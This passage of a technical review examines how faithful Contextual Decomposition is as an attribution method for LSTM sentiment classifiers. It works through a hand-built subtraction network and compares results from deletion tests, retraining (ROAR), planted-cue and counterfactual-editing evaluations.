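$$f_t = \sigma(10 - 40m_t), \qquad i_t = \sigma(-10 + 40m_t), \qquad g_t = \tanh(0.1m_t - h_{t-1})$$

The output gate has a bias of 10, so it is always open, and the output weight is −10. At an unmarked step, the forget gate is open and the input gate is closed, so the memory doesn't change. A marked number, which is always at least 0.5, closes the forget gate and opens the input gate, so the network replaces its memory with $g_t$.

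After the first marked number, the memory is about $0.1n_a$. When the second arrives, the network replaces this with about $0.1n_b - 0.1n_a$, and the output weight turns it into $n_a - n_b$. The result is within 0.01 of the right answer for every pair of numbers in the test's range, so this network would have met Arras and colleagues' accuracy standard.

With 0.9 and 0.6, it outputs 0.295. To score the first number, CD follows its memory of about 0.09 up to the second marked step, where two things should happen:

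- The network erases the old memory. The forget gate's bias alone would keep it open, and 0.6 closes it. CD credits the bias's contribution to 0.9 and treats the closing as a cross-term, so the old memory stays in the relevant part.
- The network writes the first number back with a minus sign, through $-h_{t-1}$. The input gate is open only because of 0.6, so this product is also a cross-term, and CD leaves it out of the relevant part.

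CD is left with the original memory of about +0.09, which the output weight turns into −0.89. The true contribution is +0.9.

| Method | Score of 0.9 (first) | Score of 0.6 (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| CD | −0.89 | −0.60 |
| LRP-all | 0.89 | −0.60 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.88 | −0.60 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.89 | 1.19 |

The gates here are saturated, but a better way of averaging over orders would not help because each gate has only one input besides its bias. The error comes entirely from the rule for products. Under the rule in Jumelet and colleagues' generalised CD, which assigns a phrase's content to the phrase even when the context controls the gate, the scores would be about 0.89 and −0.60.

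CD's scores also almost exactly match what this network outputs when it reads either number alone, since a single marked number $n$ gives about $-n$. CD is meant to measure what an input contributes apart from its context, and in this network it does. But a number's correct sign in the subtraction test depends on whether it came first or second, which is part of its context, so a score that didn't depend on context at all could not pass.

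But the trained networks can't all have worked like this example. If they had, CD would have had correlations of −100% with both numbers, all its relevance would have fallen on the marked steps, and its squared error would have been about 2.3. Arras and colleagues found weaker negative correlations, half of the relevance on the wrong steps and an error of 0.05. The example shows that CD's product rule can reverse a sign in an accurate network, but not how often it did so in the trained networks. Applying generalised CD's product rule to the same 50 networks would help separate the two explanations, because it changes which products the phrase keeps without changing how CD splits the gates.

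### How much the failure counts

Arras and colleagues consider passing the subtraction test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on harder problems. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019), a later book chapter with the same results, says more cautiously that a method that fails on the smallest possible LSTM is "generally a less suited method".

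It is reasonable to call the test necessary if the aim is to explain how each input affected one particular output. Many sentences also depend on order, and a negation can reverse the effect of a word much as the second number in the test reverses the sign of the stored one. Calling the test necessary is less reasonable if the aim is to measure what a word contributes without its context. CD's users often want both, and the test shows that they can't rely on a single CD score to explain how each input affected the output.

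Leave-one-out's result is a reason not to generalise too quickly from arithmetic to language. Its scores for the second number had a correlation of only −69.0%, and it put about three quarters of its relevance on unmarked steps, so by the same standard it is unreliable too. Arras and colleagues attributed this to the unfamiliar inputs that removing a number creates, since the networks had always seen two marked numbers in training. The hand-built network behaves this way. Without the second number, 0.6, it outputs about −0.9, so leave-one-out gives that number a score of 1.19.

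The relevance that leave-one-out assigns to unmarked steps may have a related cause. In training, every step contained a number with a magnitude of at least 0.5, so a step with two zeros was also new to the network. The network may use an unmarked number as a signal to keep its memory unchanged, even though the number's value doesn't affect the correct answer. Replacing the number with zero could then change the output considerably. If so, leave-one-out would be measuring a real dependence of the network on that number, although the task assigns it a score of zero.

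In sentiment analysis, removing a word usually leaves text that the network can still process sensibly. In the same paper's deletion test on movie reviews, leave-one-out and CD were both among the best methods at finding the words that supported the correct class, so a method that fails at subtraction can evidently still rank words well.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a method will work on the networks that classify reviews either, since those have many memory cells. In the chapter, Arras and colleagues report that LRP-all's results on the arithmetic task get worse when the LSTM has more cells. They suspect that larger networks also use their gates to store the numbers' values, which LRP-all would miss because it gives gates no relevance. With one cell, the candidate content has to store the numbers, which suits LRP-all.

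Another experiment in the chapter shows this weakness. An agent moves along a line, collecting a moneybag and coins, and only coins collected after the moneybag earn a reward. The researchers trained a simplified LSTM, without forget or output gates, to predict the total reward. The network stored whether the agent had the moneybag and used that information to open the input gate for a coin counter. LRP-all assigned the moneybag no relevance, while LRP-prop and LRP-half, which had failed at arithmetic, detected it.

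The chapter does not include a test of CD on this task. CD treats the product of the moneybag's effect on the gate and a coin's content as a cross-term, so it would probably give little credit to either the moneybag or the coin, whereas LRP-all at least credits the coins.

### Later tests with known answers

No later test of this kind seems to include CD. The chapter repeats the results of the original experiment, so it is not a replication.

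The closest successor is *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020), which uses LSTMs whose weights were set by hand rather than trained, so their workings are known in advance. These small networks classify strings from formal languages without error. The study tested five attribution methods, not including CD, and all five failed to produce the expected explanations. This makes CD's failure at subtraction look less exceptional.

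Work that uses CD has mostly applied it to grammar. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) extends CD to a network that combines an LSTM with an attention layer, and tests it on subject-verb agreement. Grammar determines which noun the verb should agree with, but a trained network can choose the right verb form for another reason, such as a nearby noun that has the same number as the subject. A low score for the subject could therefore be an error of the method or an accurate description of the network.

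## Does it find important words less well than simpler methods?

A deletion test removes the words that a method ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. It needs neither human labels nor a linear model as a reference, and it uses ordinary reviews instead of arithmetic. Two studies ran this test on CD, using LSTMs that classify film reviews. Arras and colleagues found that CD did as well as leave-one-out, but Chen and colleagues called CD the worst method they tried.

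### Removing up to three words

Arras and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM, which is two LSTMs that read the sentence in opposite directions and share an output layer. It classified SST sentences into five sentiment classes with 46.3% accuracy, and as positive or negative with 82.9% accuracy. They kept the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. They scored every word for the true class once, using the intact sentence, and then removed one, two or three words.

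The test ran in two directions. In sentences that the network had classified correctly, they removed the words with the highest scores, which should make accuracy fall. In sentences that it had classified wrongly, they removed the words with the lowest scores. Those words should be the ones that count against the true class, so accuracy should rise. They then put the change in accuracy, $\Delta$, on a common scale:

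$$100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{leave-one-out}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

Deleting random words therefore scores 0, and deleting words in the order given by leave-one-out scores 100. The version of leave-one-out used to set the 100 mark measures how much the class's probability changes when each word is deleted separately. It has a built-in advantage because the test also deletes words, taking out the few ranked highest.

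| Method | Removing supporting words | Removing opposing words |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (probability) | 100 | 100 |
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Leave-one-out (class score) | 96 | 50 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient×Input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP-prop | 15 | 11 |
| LRP-abs | −1 | −1 |
| LRP-half | −3 | 3 |

The standard deviations were below 16 points for supporting words and below 5 for opposing words, so the top four methods in the first column are too close to rank. CD is well ahead of the simpler Gradient×Input. LRP-all does as well as CD and needs only one forward and one backward pass.

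CD did worse on opposing words, but part of its shortfall from 100 comes from considering only one class's score, not from the decomposition itself. Suppose a sentence's scores for "positive" and "very positive" are both 2, and the other classes are negligible. One word contributes 1 to the first score and 2 to the second. Removing it lowers the scores to 1 and 0, which raises the probability of "positive" from 0.5 to 0.73. A method that uses only the score for "positive" would still count the word as supporting that class.

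CD, LRP-all and the class-score version of leave-one-out all have this problem, so the fair comparison is between CD's 36 and the other two methods' 49 and 50. CD users can also avoid the problem by comparing a word's scores for the competing classes, as Murdoch and colleagues recommend.

The remaining gap of about 13 points may come from CD giving credit to words whose content the network has discarded. In a sentence that opens with a complaint and then turns positive, the network may have erased most of what it stored about "terrible". CD can still give the word a strongly negative score, as it gave "good" a positive one in "good but". One of the three deletions then removes a word that no longer matters, whereas LRP-all and leave-one-out would score that word near zero. This explanation would fit the results, but Arras and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

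### Removing a fifth of the words

Chen and colleagues included CD as a baseline for a method of their own, HEDGE (Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation). HEDGE starts with the whole text and keeps splitting it into smaller spans, each time at the point where the two halves interact least. For neighbouring spans $a$ and $b$, it measures the interaction as

$$\gamma(a, b, S) = f(S \cup \{a,b\}) - f(S \cup \{a\}) - f(S \cup \{b\}) + f(S)$$

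Here $f$ is the probability of the predicted class when padding tokens replace every word not listed, and $S$ is a set of other spans left in the text. HEDGE averages $\gamma$ over the possible choices of $S$, using Shapley weights. To save computation, it considers only two neighbouring spans. The weights are 1/3 for keeping neither neighbour, 1/6 for each of the two ways to keep just one, and 1/3 for keeping both.

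The first "not good" example has no neighbours. With class scores instead of probabilities, the formula gives −2 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = −3, the same interaction as before.

The splitting ends with single words, but it plays no part in ranking them. For a span $s$ of any length, the importance score is

$$\psi(s) = f_{\hat{y}}(s) - \max_{y' \neq \hat{y}} f_{y'}(s)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the class the network predicted for the whole text. The score is the lead of that class over its closest rival when the network sees only the span. For single words, HEDGE is therefore almost the same as direct feed, the simple baseline in Jin and colleagues' tests.

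The LSTM in this study had a single layer with 300 hidden units, and its accuracy was 84.2% on SST and 87.0% on IMDB. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on the SST test set and on 2,000 randomly chosen IMDB reviews. They deleted the top-ranked 20% of the words in each text and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability. This average is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

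$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(\hat{y} \mid x_i) - p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x}_i^{(k)})\big]$$

where $\tilde{x}_i^{(k)}$ is text $i$ without its top $k$ per cent of words. They also replaced the same share of words with padding and averaged the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. They call this the log-odds score, although it compares probabilities and not odds. A good ranking gives a high AOPC and a strongly negative log-odds score.

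| Method | SST AOPC | SST log-odds | IMDB AOPC | IMDB log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | −0.466 | 0.783 | −1.873 |
| SampleShapley | 0.450 | −0.454 | 0.757 | −1.597 |
| LIME | 0.444 | −0.449 | 0.764 | −1.810 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | −0.443 | 0.630 | −1.409 |
| L-Shapley | 0.431 | −0.436 | 0.637 | −1.463 |
| C-Shapley | 0.423 | −0.425 | 0.629 | −1.427 |
| CD | 0.384 | −0.382 | 0.495 | −1.190 |
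| KernelSHAP | 0.360 | −0.361 | 0.542 | −1.261 |

SampleShapley is the sampling estimate of Shapley values, here with 100 samples. L-Shapley and C-Shapley are faster approximations that concentrate on nearby words.

The claim that CD performed worst holds for IMDB, where it comes last on both measures, but not for SST, where it ranks seventh of eight, ahead of KernelSHAP on both. Leave-one-out beats CD on both measures for both datasets. Assuming natural logarithms, a typical IMDB review kept 30% of its original probability without CD's top words and 24% without leave-one-out's.

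Chen and colleagues give no error bars, but if the falls in probability lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the standard error of an average over 1,821 SST sentences is at most about 0.012. The gaps between CD and leave-one-out, 0.057 on SST and 0.135 on IMDB, are several times larger, so the choice of texts is unlikely to explain them. The gap of 0.024 between CD and KernelSHAP on SST is less certain.

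The results cover only one LSTM per dataset, so differences between networks are harder to rule out. In the subtraction test, CD's results varied widely among networks that had all learned the same task. Other methods can be just as sensitive to the model. LIME ranked second on IMDB with the LSTM, but when Chen and colleagues applied it to BERT, it had by far the lowest AOPC of all the methods. It scored 0.134 on SST and 0.060 on IMDB, compared with 0.464 and 0.335 for leave-one-out.

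### How far apart are the two studies?

Besides CD, leave-one-out is the only method that appears in both studies. Arras and colleagues excluded LIME and the Shapley methods because these rely on sampling or optimisation, and Chen and colleagues included neither LRP nor a gradient method. CD can look better in the first study partly because that study omits the strongest competing methods from the second.

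For the shared pair, a rough conversion to the scale from 0 to 100 is possible. The 2020 results don't include random deletion, so its effect has to be a guess. If deleting a random fifth of the words lowered the probability by 0.1 on average, CD would score

$$100 \times \frac{0.384 - 0.1}{0.441 - 0.1} = 83$$

on SST and 75 on IMDB. If random deletion had no effect at all, the scores would be 87 and 79. One study measures accuracy and the other probability, so the scales don't match exactly. Even so, 83 or 87 is not far from the 92 that Arras and colleagues found on SST, given a standard deviation of up to 16. The two verdicts sound much further apart than the SST results are. The larger shortfall is on IMDB, which only the later study used.

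The texts and the number of words deleted may explain some of the difference. Deleting 20% removes four words from a 20-word sentence but forty from a 200-word review. A method must rank many moderately important words correctly to do well on the review, whereas deleting one to three words mostly tests whether it can find the most important ones. Chen and colleagues report that leave-one-out did better than HEDGE when they removed only a small share of the words, so the ranking of the methods can depend on the share removed.

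The accuracy measure may also hide differences between methods. It changes only when another class scores higher than the original one, and with five classes, two can easily have similar scores. Deleting one well-chosen word may then be enough to change the prediction, and a method gains nothing by finding a slightly better word. AOPC counts every fall in probability, even when the predicted class stays the same.

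Arras and colleagues explained the true class, while Chen and colleagues explained the predicted class, but the two are the same when a sentence is classified correctly. This difference therefore can't explain CD's good result on supporting words.

Long reviews may be a particular problem for CD because its errors at the forget gate can build up. Suppose the gate keeps 95% of a word's memory at each later step, but CD's share for the bias and the phrase is only 90%. After ten more words, the relevant part is 58% of what the network has kept, and after a hundred it is 0.4%. An early word could then drop far down the ranking even if the network still used it. The error could also go the other way, as in "good but". A bidirectional LSTM limits this kind of damage because it reads the text in both directions, so a word at the start in one direction is at the end in the other. Chen and colleagues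 do not describe their LSTM as bidirectional.

### The unknown version of the code

A difference in code could matter as much as any of these. The small change that Arras and colleagues made to the released CD program excludes the word at the stop position from the chosen phrase. To score word $k$, they called the program with $k$ as the start and $k+1$ as the stop. In the original program, the same call would have counted the next word as part of the phrase too. They report that the change helped CD in all their experiments, but not by how much.

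Chen and colleagues do not say which CD program they used or how they marked the start and end of a word. They also do not say whether they ranked words by CD's score for the predicted class alone or by how much that score exceeded the other class's. They name existing code only for agglomerative CD (ACD), for which they used the developers' implementation.

The instructions in their public repository, UVa-NLP's *HEDGE*, describe how to run HEDGE on IMDB with each of the three networks, but mention no code for CD or any other baseline. An indexing error would be a simple explanation for a poor ranking, since it would mix each word's score with its neighbour's, but there is no evidence that the 2020 results contain one. The repository offers the trained models for download, so a researcher could score the same LSTM with both versions of the line and see how much of the gap disappears.

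### Phrases instead of words

Chen and colleagues also compared HEDGE with ACD on phrases, in a test they call cohesion. They took the most important span each method found and moved its words to random positions in the text. They repeated this 100 times per text and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability. A large fall suggests that the network used the words as a unit.

With the LSTM, the fall was 0.020 on SST and 0.050 on IMDB for HEDGE's spans, and 0.015 and 0.038 for ACD's. HEDGE scored higher, but both methods' spans mattered little as units, and a gap of half a percentage point on SST is weak evidence for either method. With BERT, HEDGE's spans gave falls of 0.124 and 0.103. The LSTM scores were probably low because word order had little effect on this network's predictions, at least in the spans the two methods picked.

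A survey then tested whether people could use the explanations. Nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, saw the top-ranked word or phrase for each of 100 IMDB reviews and guessed whether the LSTM had predicted "positive" or "negative". They could also answer that they couldn't tell. For the two methods that produce phrases, Chen and colleagues limited the length to five words. The share of guesses that matched the network was:

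| Method | Matching guesses |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.82 |
| SampleShapley | 0.78 |
| L-Shapley | 0.75 |
| C-Shapley | 0.73 |
| ACD | 0.68 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.56 |

With 100 reviews, each share has a sampling error of roughly three to five percentage points, so the difference between ACD and both leave-one-out and LIME is probably real. The survey did not include plain CD. ACD builds on CD scores but also joins words into phrases, so a poor choice of phrase could lower its result even if the word scores were good.

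An explanation can do well in the survey if the ordinary meaning of its phrases matches the prediction, whether or not it is faithful to the network. The same problem affects an example in which the LSTM misclassified a negative SST review as positive. HEDGE scored "bravura" as positive and "emptiness" as negative, and showed "bravura exercise" turning "in emptiness" positive. Chen and colleagues faulted ACD for scoring "bravura" as negative and "emptiness" as positive. HEDGE's explanation makes more sense to a reader, but the network may not have treated either word as a reader would.

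### Is context dependence the cause?

Chen and colleagues wrote that CD's poor ranking validated the limitation described by Jin and colleagues, who objected that a phrase's relevant part changes with the words around it. The results in the table don't show that this caused the poor ranking. Leave-one-out, LIME and SampleShapley scores also depend on the surrounding words by design, yet all three methods beat CD on both datasets. If context dependence were enough to make a ranking poor, they should have done badly too.

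Context can even help identify important words, because a deletion test measures how removing a word changes the model's prediction for a specific document. A word that repeats what several others have already made clear should rank low, whatever it means on its own.

HEDGE's success is better evidence for Jin and colleagues' view. Its word scores come from the network's response to each word alone, which is close to what CD is meant to measure, and they produced the best ranking. In this LSTM, a word's own contribution was therefore a good guide to its importance. The low cohesion scores also support this, since a word's contribution and its importance can't differ much in a network that mostly adds up the sentiment of its words. Isolating a word's own contribution was therefore not a great handicap for CD in this test, and it seems more likely that CD estimated the contribution badly.

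Possible sources of such errors include the averaging rule that Jin and colleagues criticised, the forget-gate errors in long reviews, the undivided output gate and a mistake in the code. CD also scored 92 in the 2019 test even with the averaging rule. The 2020 result is therefore consistent with the critique but does not confirm it.

An experiment could separate these causes by changing one rule at a time on the same trained network. Replacing only the activation rule would test Jin and colleagues' explanation. Replacing only the product rule, with the one from Jumelet and colleagues' generalised CD, would test the effect of the forget gates. Comparing CD with Jin and colleagues' SCD would not separate them, because SCD changes both rules.

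### Comparisons that leave CD out

The closest relative of these tests that uses LSTMs does not include CD. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, introduced a method called REAT, which credits each word with the change it makes to the hidden state and then reduces the credit by whatever the network later forgets. In the notation used for CD, its score for word $t$ and class $j$ simplifies to

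$$W_j\Big(o_T \odot \Big[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big] \odot \big[\tanh(c_t) - f_t \odot \tanh(c_{t-1})\big]\Big)$$

These scores add up exactly to the class score. If tanh left its input unchanged, the last bracket would equal $i_t \odot g_t$, and REAT would match the corrected cell decomposition of 2017. REAT is therefore closer to that predecessor of CD than to CD. Like the predecessor, it uses the forget gates' actual values, so it would give "good" a score of about zero in "good but".

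Du and colleagues deleted whole clauses and not single words, because they had found that removing an irrelevant word could upset the network by breaking the grammar. They collected 142 SST texts made of two parts joined by "but", deleted the part with the higher score and measured the average fall in probability. On the LSTM, the results were:

| Method | Average fall |
|---|---|
| REAT | 0.318 |
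| Integrated gradients | 0.253 |
| Gradient (length of the vector) | 0.243 |
| REAT without forgetting | 0.207 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.199 |
| LIME | 0.188 |

With so few texts, the standard error of each figure could be as high as 0.04, so REAT's lead over integrated gradients is uncertain. Taking forgetting into account raised REAT's result from 0.207 to 0.318, which suggests that what the network discards matters in sentences of this type. LIME comes last here, though it was among the best methods on the LSTM in the 2020 study. Du and colleagues scored clauses by summing word scores for every method except the two versions of REAT, and this may have lowered LIME's result.

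They also checked 78 SST texts that contain both a clearly positive and a clearly negative adjective. REAT scored the positive adjective higher in 89.7% of cases on the LSTM, compared with 80.8% for both LIME and Gradient×Input and 52.6% for integrated gradients. This tests agreement with word lists that people compiled, so it has the same weakness as the 2018 word test. The "but" texts would be more informative for CD, because a clause before "but" is a likely place for CD to assign importance to content that the network has dropped.

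No study after 2020 seems to have repeated a word-deletion test with CD on an LSTM. Practical obstacles may partly explain this. According to the Alan Turing Institute's reference page *Contextual Decomposition*, few standard libraries include the method, so users often have to program it themselves. The page also describes the method as unsuitable for transformers, although Hsu and colleagues have adapted it for them. Researchers have also not agreed on how to run such comparisons. In *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a survey since extended to include papers from 2025, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) judge that evaluation protocols for explanations are still immature.

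## How much can deleting words prove?

A deletion test measures how far a prediction falls when certain words are deleted. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that give each input a score, lists this as one of several non-equivalent ways to measure faithfulness. Another is to check whether the scores add up to the output. CD fails that check by design because its word scores leave out interactions. This omission also affects CD's results in deletion tests.

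### What disappears with a word

Let $f$ be a network's output when only the listed words are present, and suppose that an empty text gives zero. For two words $a$ and $b$, the interaction $I(a,b)$ is whatever their separate outputs do not account for:

$$f(a,b) = f(a) + f(b) + I(a,b)$$

Deleting $b$ leaves $f(a)$, so the output falls by $f(b)$ plus the interaction $I(a,b)$. In the hand-worked "not good" network, "good" alone gives 0.182, "not" alone gives −0.058, and the interaction is −0.035. Zeroing "good" lowers the output by 0.147, and zeroing "not" raises it by 0.093. The CD scores here, 0.185 for "good" and −0.056 for "not", are close to what each word gives alone, whereas the deletion test also includes the interaction.

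Both quantities put these two words in the same order, but in a longer text the order can change. In the first "not good" example, "good" adds 2 to the positive score, "not" subtracts 1 and their combination subtracts another 3. Adding the word "slow", which subtracts 1.5 and doesn't interact with the other words, brings the total to −3.5. If this score is the logarithm of the odds, the probability of "negative" is 0.97.

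| Word | Own contribution to "negative" | Fall in the "negative" score after deletion | Probability of "negative" after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 1 | 4 | 0.38 |
| "slow" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| "good" | −2 | 1 | 0.92 |

A method that measured each word's own contribution without error would delete "slow" first, and the network would still predict "negative" with a probability of 0.88. Leave-one-out would delete "not" first, which would reverse the prediction. Even a flawless version of CD would therefore score worse than leave-one-out on texts like this one.

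Neither deletion study on CD proposes this explanation, and no published experiment seems to have tested it. It follows from CD's definition, but it can explain only part of the gap, because HEDGE's word scores also leave out interactions and still gave the best ranking. Interactions could matter more where one negation decides the class and the test deletes only one to three words, as in the 2019 study.

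The mismatch also doesn't excuse CD's ranking for a user who asks which words drove the prediction above. That user needs to see "not" at the top of the list, and CD's single-word scores would put it below "slow".

A sufficiency test would suit CD better. It keeps only the highest-ranked words and measures how much of the prediction remains. These words keep their own contributions and their interactions with each other but lose their interactions with the deleted words, which is close to how CD treats a phrase. In the example, keeping only "slow" gives "negative" a probability of 0.82, while keeping only "not" gives it 0.73, so the test favors the ranking by own contribution. Neither deletion study included such a test.

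### The advantage of leave-one-out

Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn and ranks first the word whose removal lowers the probability most. No other method can therefore score higher on a test that deletes one word and measures the fall in probability, provided the test removes words in the same way as leave-one-out.

Arras and colleagues acknowledged that the probability version of leave-one-out works "in a similar way to the perturbation experiment itself", and pointed out that nobody had tuned LRP-all or CD towards that experiment. Chen and colleagues suspected the same cause when leave-one-out beat their own method in tests that deleted only a small share of the words.

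The guarantee no longer holds once a second word is deleted. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful". Either word alone keeps the probability of "positive" at 0.95, and removing both lowers it to 0.5. Leave-one-out gives each word a score of zero because it never removes both. Long reviews tend to repeat an opinion in several ways, which may be why LIME did so much better than leave-one-out on IMDB. Some of LIME's random samples lack both words, so its linear model can give each some credit.

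LIME thus also resembles the test, which could explain part of its lead over CD. But KernelSHAP works in much the same way and ranked below CD on SST, so masking words is evidently not enough to do well on the test.

LRP, like CD, computes all its scores from the intact sentence, so its lead on opposing words cannot come from a resemblance to the word-deletion test. The test's bias towards leave-one-out is a reason to discount that method's lead over CD, but most of the case against CD's word rankings remains.

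### Sentences unlike the training data

Deleting words also produces text that may be unlike the network's training data. If the prediction then falls, the cause may be the loss of an important word or just the unfamiliarity of the remaining text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern by defining faithfulness with two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of changing the input, and the network's training must have covered inputs changed in that way. An ordinary deletion test checks the first condition, but usually on inputs that the training didn't cover.

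Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual texts become when words are erased. They used Gemma-2b, a transformer language model, and counted a text as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original SST sentences. For a version of the model not trained on the task, erasing the top-ranked words made between 20% and 81% of the texts out of distribution, depending on which attribution method ranked the words. For a version trained on the task, the share was below 3%.

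The second figure is somewhat reassuring for the tests on CD, since those LSTMs were also trained on the reviews they classified. But a large transformer is a poor stand-in for an LSTM with 300 hidden units. The range from 20% to 81% is also a concern, because the damage can differ between methods, and a comparison is fair only if the damage is about equal for all of them.

### Retraining after each removal

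One remedy is to train the network on texts with words masked, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. ROAR ("remove and retrain") does this, and began in computer vision. For text, it uses the explanation method to rank the words in every example of a dataset, masks the top 10%, trains a new network on the masked data and measures its accuracy. It then repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on. If accuracy falls further than it does after random masking, the explanation method has found words that carry information about the label.

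Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* that redundant words can make a good ranking look bad. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a method may correctly pick "great", but a network retrained without "great" can learn the same sentiment from "liked". Their recursive version of ROAR therefore computes a new ranking with the retrained network after every step, so that "liked" can move to the top once "great" is gone. On an artificial problem with four informative features out of sixteen, recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal, unlike the original version.

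They applied it to LSTMs with an attention layer and to RoBERTa, a transformer, on eight datasets. They compared four methods (attention weights, the gradient, Gradient×Input and integrated gradients), and none was consistently the best. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient and rarely did enough better to justify it.

CD was not among the four, and including it would be slow because ROAR needs scores for every training example and CD needs one pass per word. IMDB has 25,000 training reviews of about 181 tokens each, so one round of scoring would take roughly 4.5 million passes. The recursive version of ROAR needs a new round at each step.

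Retraining also means that ROAR measures the accuracy of a different network from the one whose prediction needed explaining. It therefore tests whether the chosen words are useful for the task. A method could correctly identify an odd cue that only the original network relied on without improving its ROAR score.

### Planting the answer in the data

A second remedy is to make some words important on purpose and leave the text whole when testing the explanations. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted invented words into copies of real reviews and set the label according to those words. They used three kinds of cue:

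- a single word that determines the label;
- a word that determines the label only if a certain other word is also present;
- a pair of words whose order determines the label.

They trained LSTMs and BERT models on a mix of these examples and the original data. To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they checked that it classified nearly every new example with a cue correctly, and that a network trained only on the original data did no better than chance on the same examples. A good attribution method should then rank the planted words highest. The table shows, for the LSTMs, the share of planted words that each of four methods ranked first for single cues or in the top two for pairs.

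| Method | SST: single / in context / ordered | IMDB: single / in context / ordered |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (3,000 samples) | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients (zero baseline) | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.67 / 0.80 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 |
| Gradient (length of the vector) | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 |

All four methods find single words almost perfectly but do worse on pairs, so a method that looks reliable on one kind of cue can fail on another, even with the same architecture and reviews. Bastings and colleagues did not test CD or leave-one-out.

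The cue that depends on a second word would be an especially informative test of CD. Suppose the two words together add 3 to the class score and neither adds anything alone. Leave-one-out gives each word a score of 3, while a perfect measure of each word's own contribution would give both words 0 and the pair 3. If CD works as intended, the cue should appear in its phrase score but not in its single-word scores.

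Madsen and colleagues considered planted cues the most valid of the existing alternatives to ROAR, but noted that a network may behave very differently on texts with such a cue than on ordinary ones. A method that finds planted cues may therefore still rank the words in a normal film review poorly.

Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, changed only the labels of the texts. They picked two words at random from the vocabulary and gave the same label to every training text that contained both words, regardless of its original label. After checking that the trained classifier followed this rule at least 90% of the time, they took the test texts whose label the rule had reversed and counted how many of the two words each explanation method recovered. They compared LIME, SHAP and a greedy method that removes the words whose absence changes the output most.

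The greedy method was the best or among the best in most cases, although it did poorly on decision trees. This matters for judging CD because greedy removal is closely related to leave-one-out, and the score here does not come from deleting anything. Leave-one-out's strength is therefore unlikely to be only an artefact of deletion tests.

Sippy and colleagues found the result surprising, since the greedy method does not model interactions and their rule depends on an interaction. But removing a word also removes its interactions, so removing either word of the pair can show the rule's full effect. The choice of rule may therefore have favoured the greedy method. The study used only classifiers that ignore word order, not LSTMs, and did not include CD.

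In a more recent variant, *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) joined sentences from different classes into one text, called a mosaic. An explanation for one class should credit the sentences from that class. Integrated gradients did best overall among six methods on three classification tasks. The mosaic test resembles the 2018 tests on phrases that oppose their surroundings, where CD was strongest. Both rely on labels that may not match what the network used.

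### Keeping the text natural and the comparison equal

Other recent work also changes the input but tries to do so more carefully. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh masked the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and had a second language model, trained for this purpose, fill the gaps with words that would reverse the prediction. If the prediction did not change, they masked another 10%, up to half of the text. A better attribution method should need fewer replacements.

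On SST, with the Gemma model trained on the task and one of their three editing models, the average share of tokens masked was 33.5% for the length of the gradient, 35.5% for leave-one-out, 40.5% for Gradient×Input and 44.6% for random words. KernelSHAP, at 44.1%, and integrated gradients, at 45.7%, did about as well as chance. CD was not in the comparison. Leave-one-out again came close to the top, this time on text that was nearly always in distribution, so broken sentences cannot be the whole reason for its good results either. (*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* applies the same idea to images and uses a generative model to fill in the masked regions.)

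Basu and Chakraborty (2026) show in *ICE* how much the way of changing the text can matter. They kept the top 20% of the tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with passages from other examples. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens and counted how often the explanation's choice preserved more of the prediction than the random set did. A useless explanation should do so about half the time.

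For the attention weights of a Llama 3.2 model, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. The explanation and the network were the same in both cases. On IMDB, replacement gave the higher win rate, 91.8% compared with 71.3% for deletion. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both rates and treating a large gap between them as a measure of uncertainty.

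They tested only attention and gradients, so the size of such a gap for CD is unknown. Chen and colleagues used both deletion and padding, and CD ranked equally poorly each time. This makes its poor rank somewhat more credible, though neither operation produces natural text.

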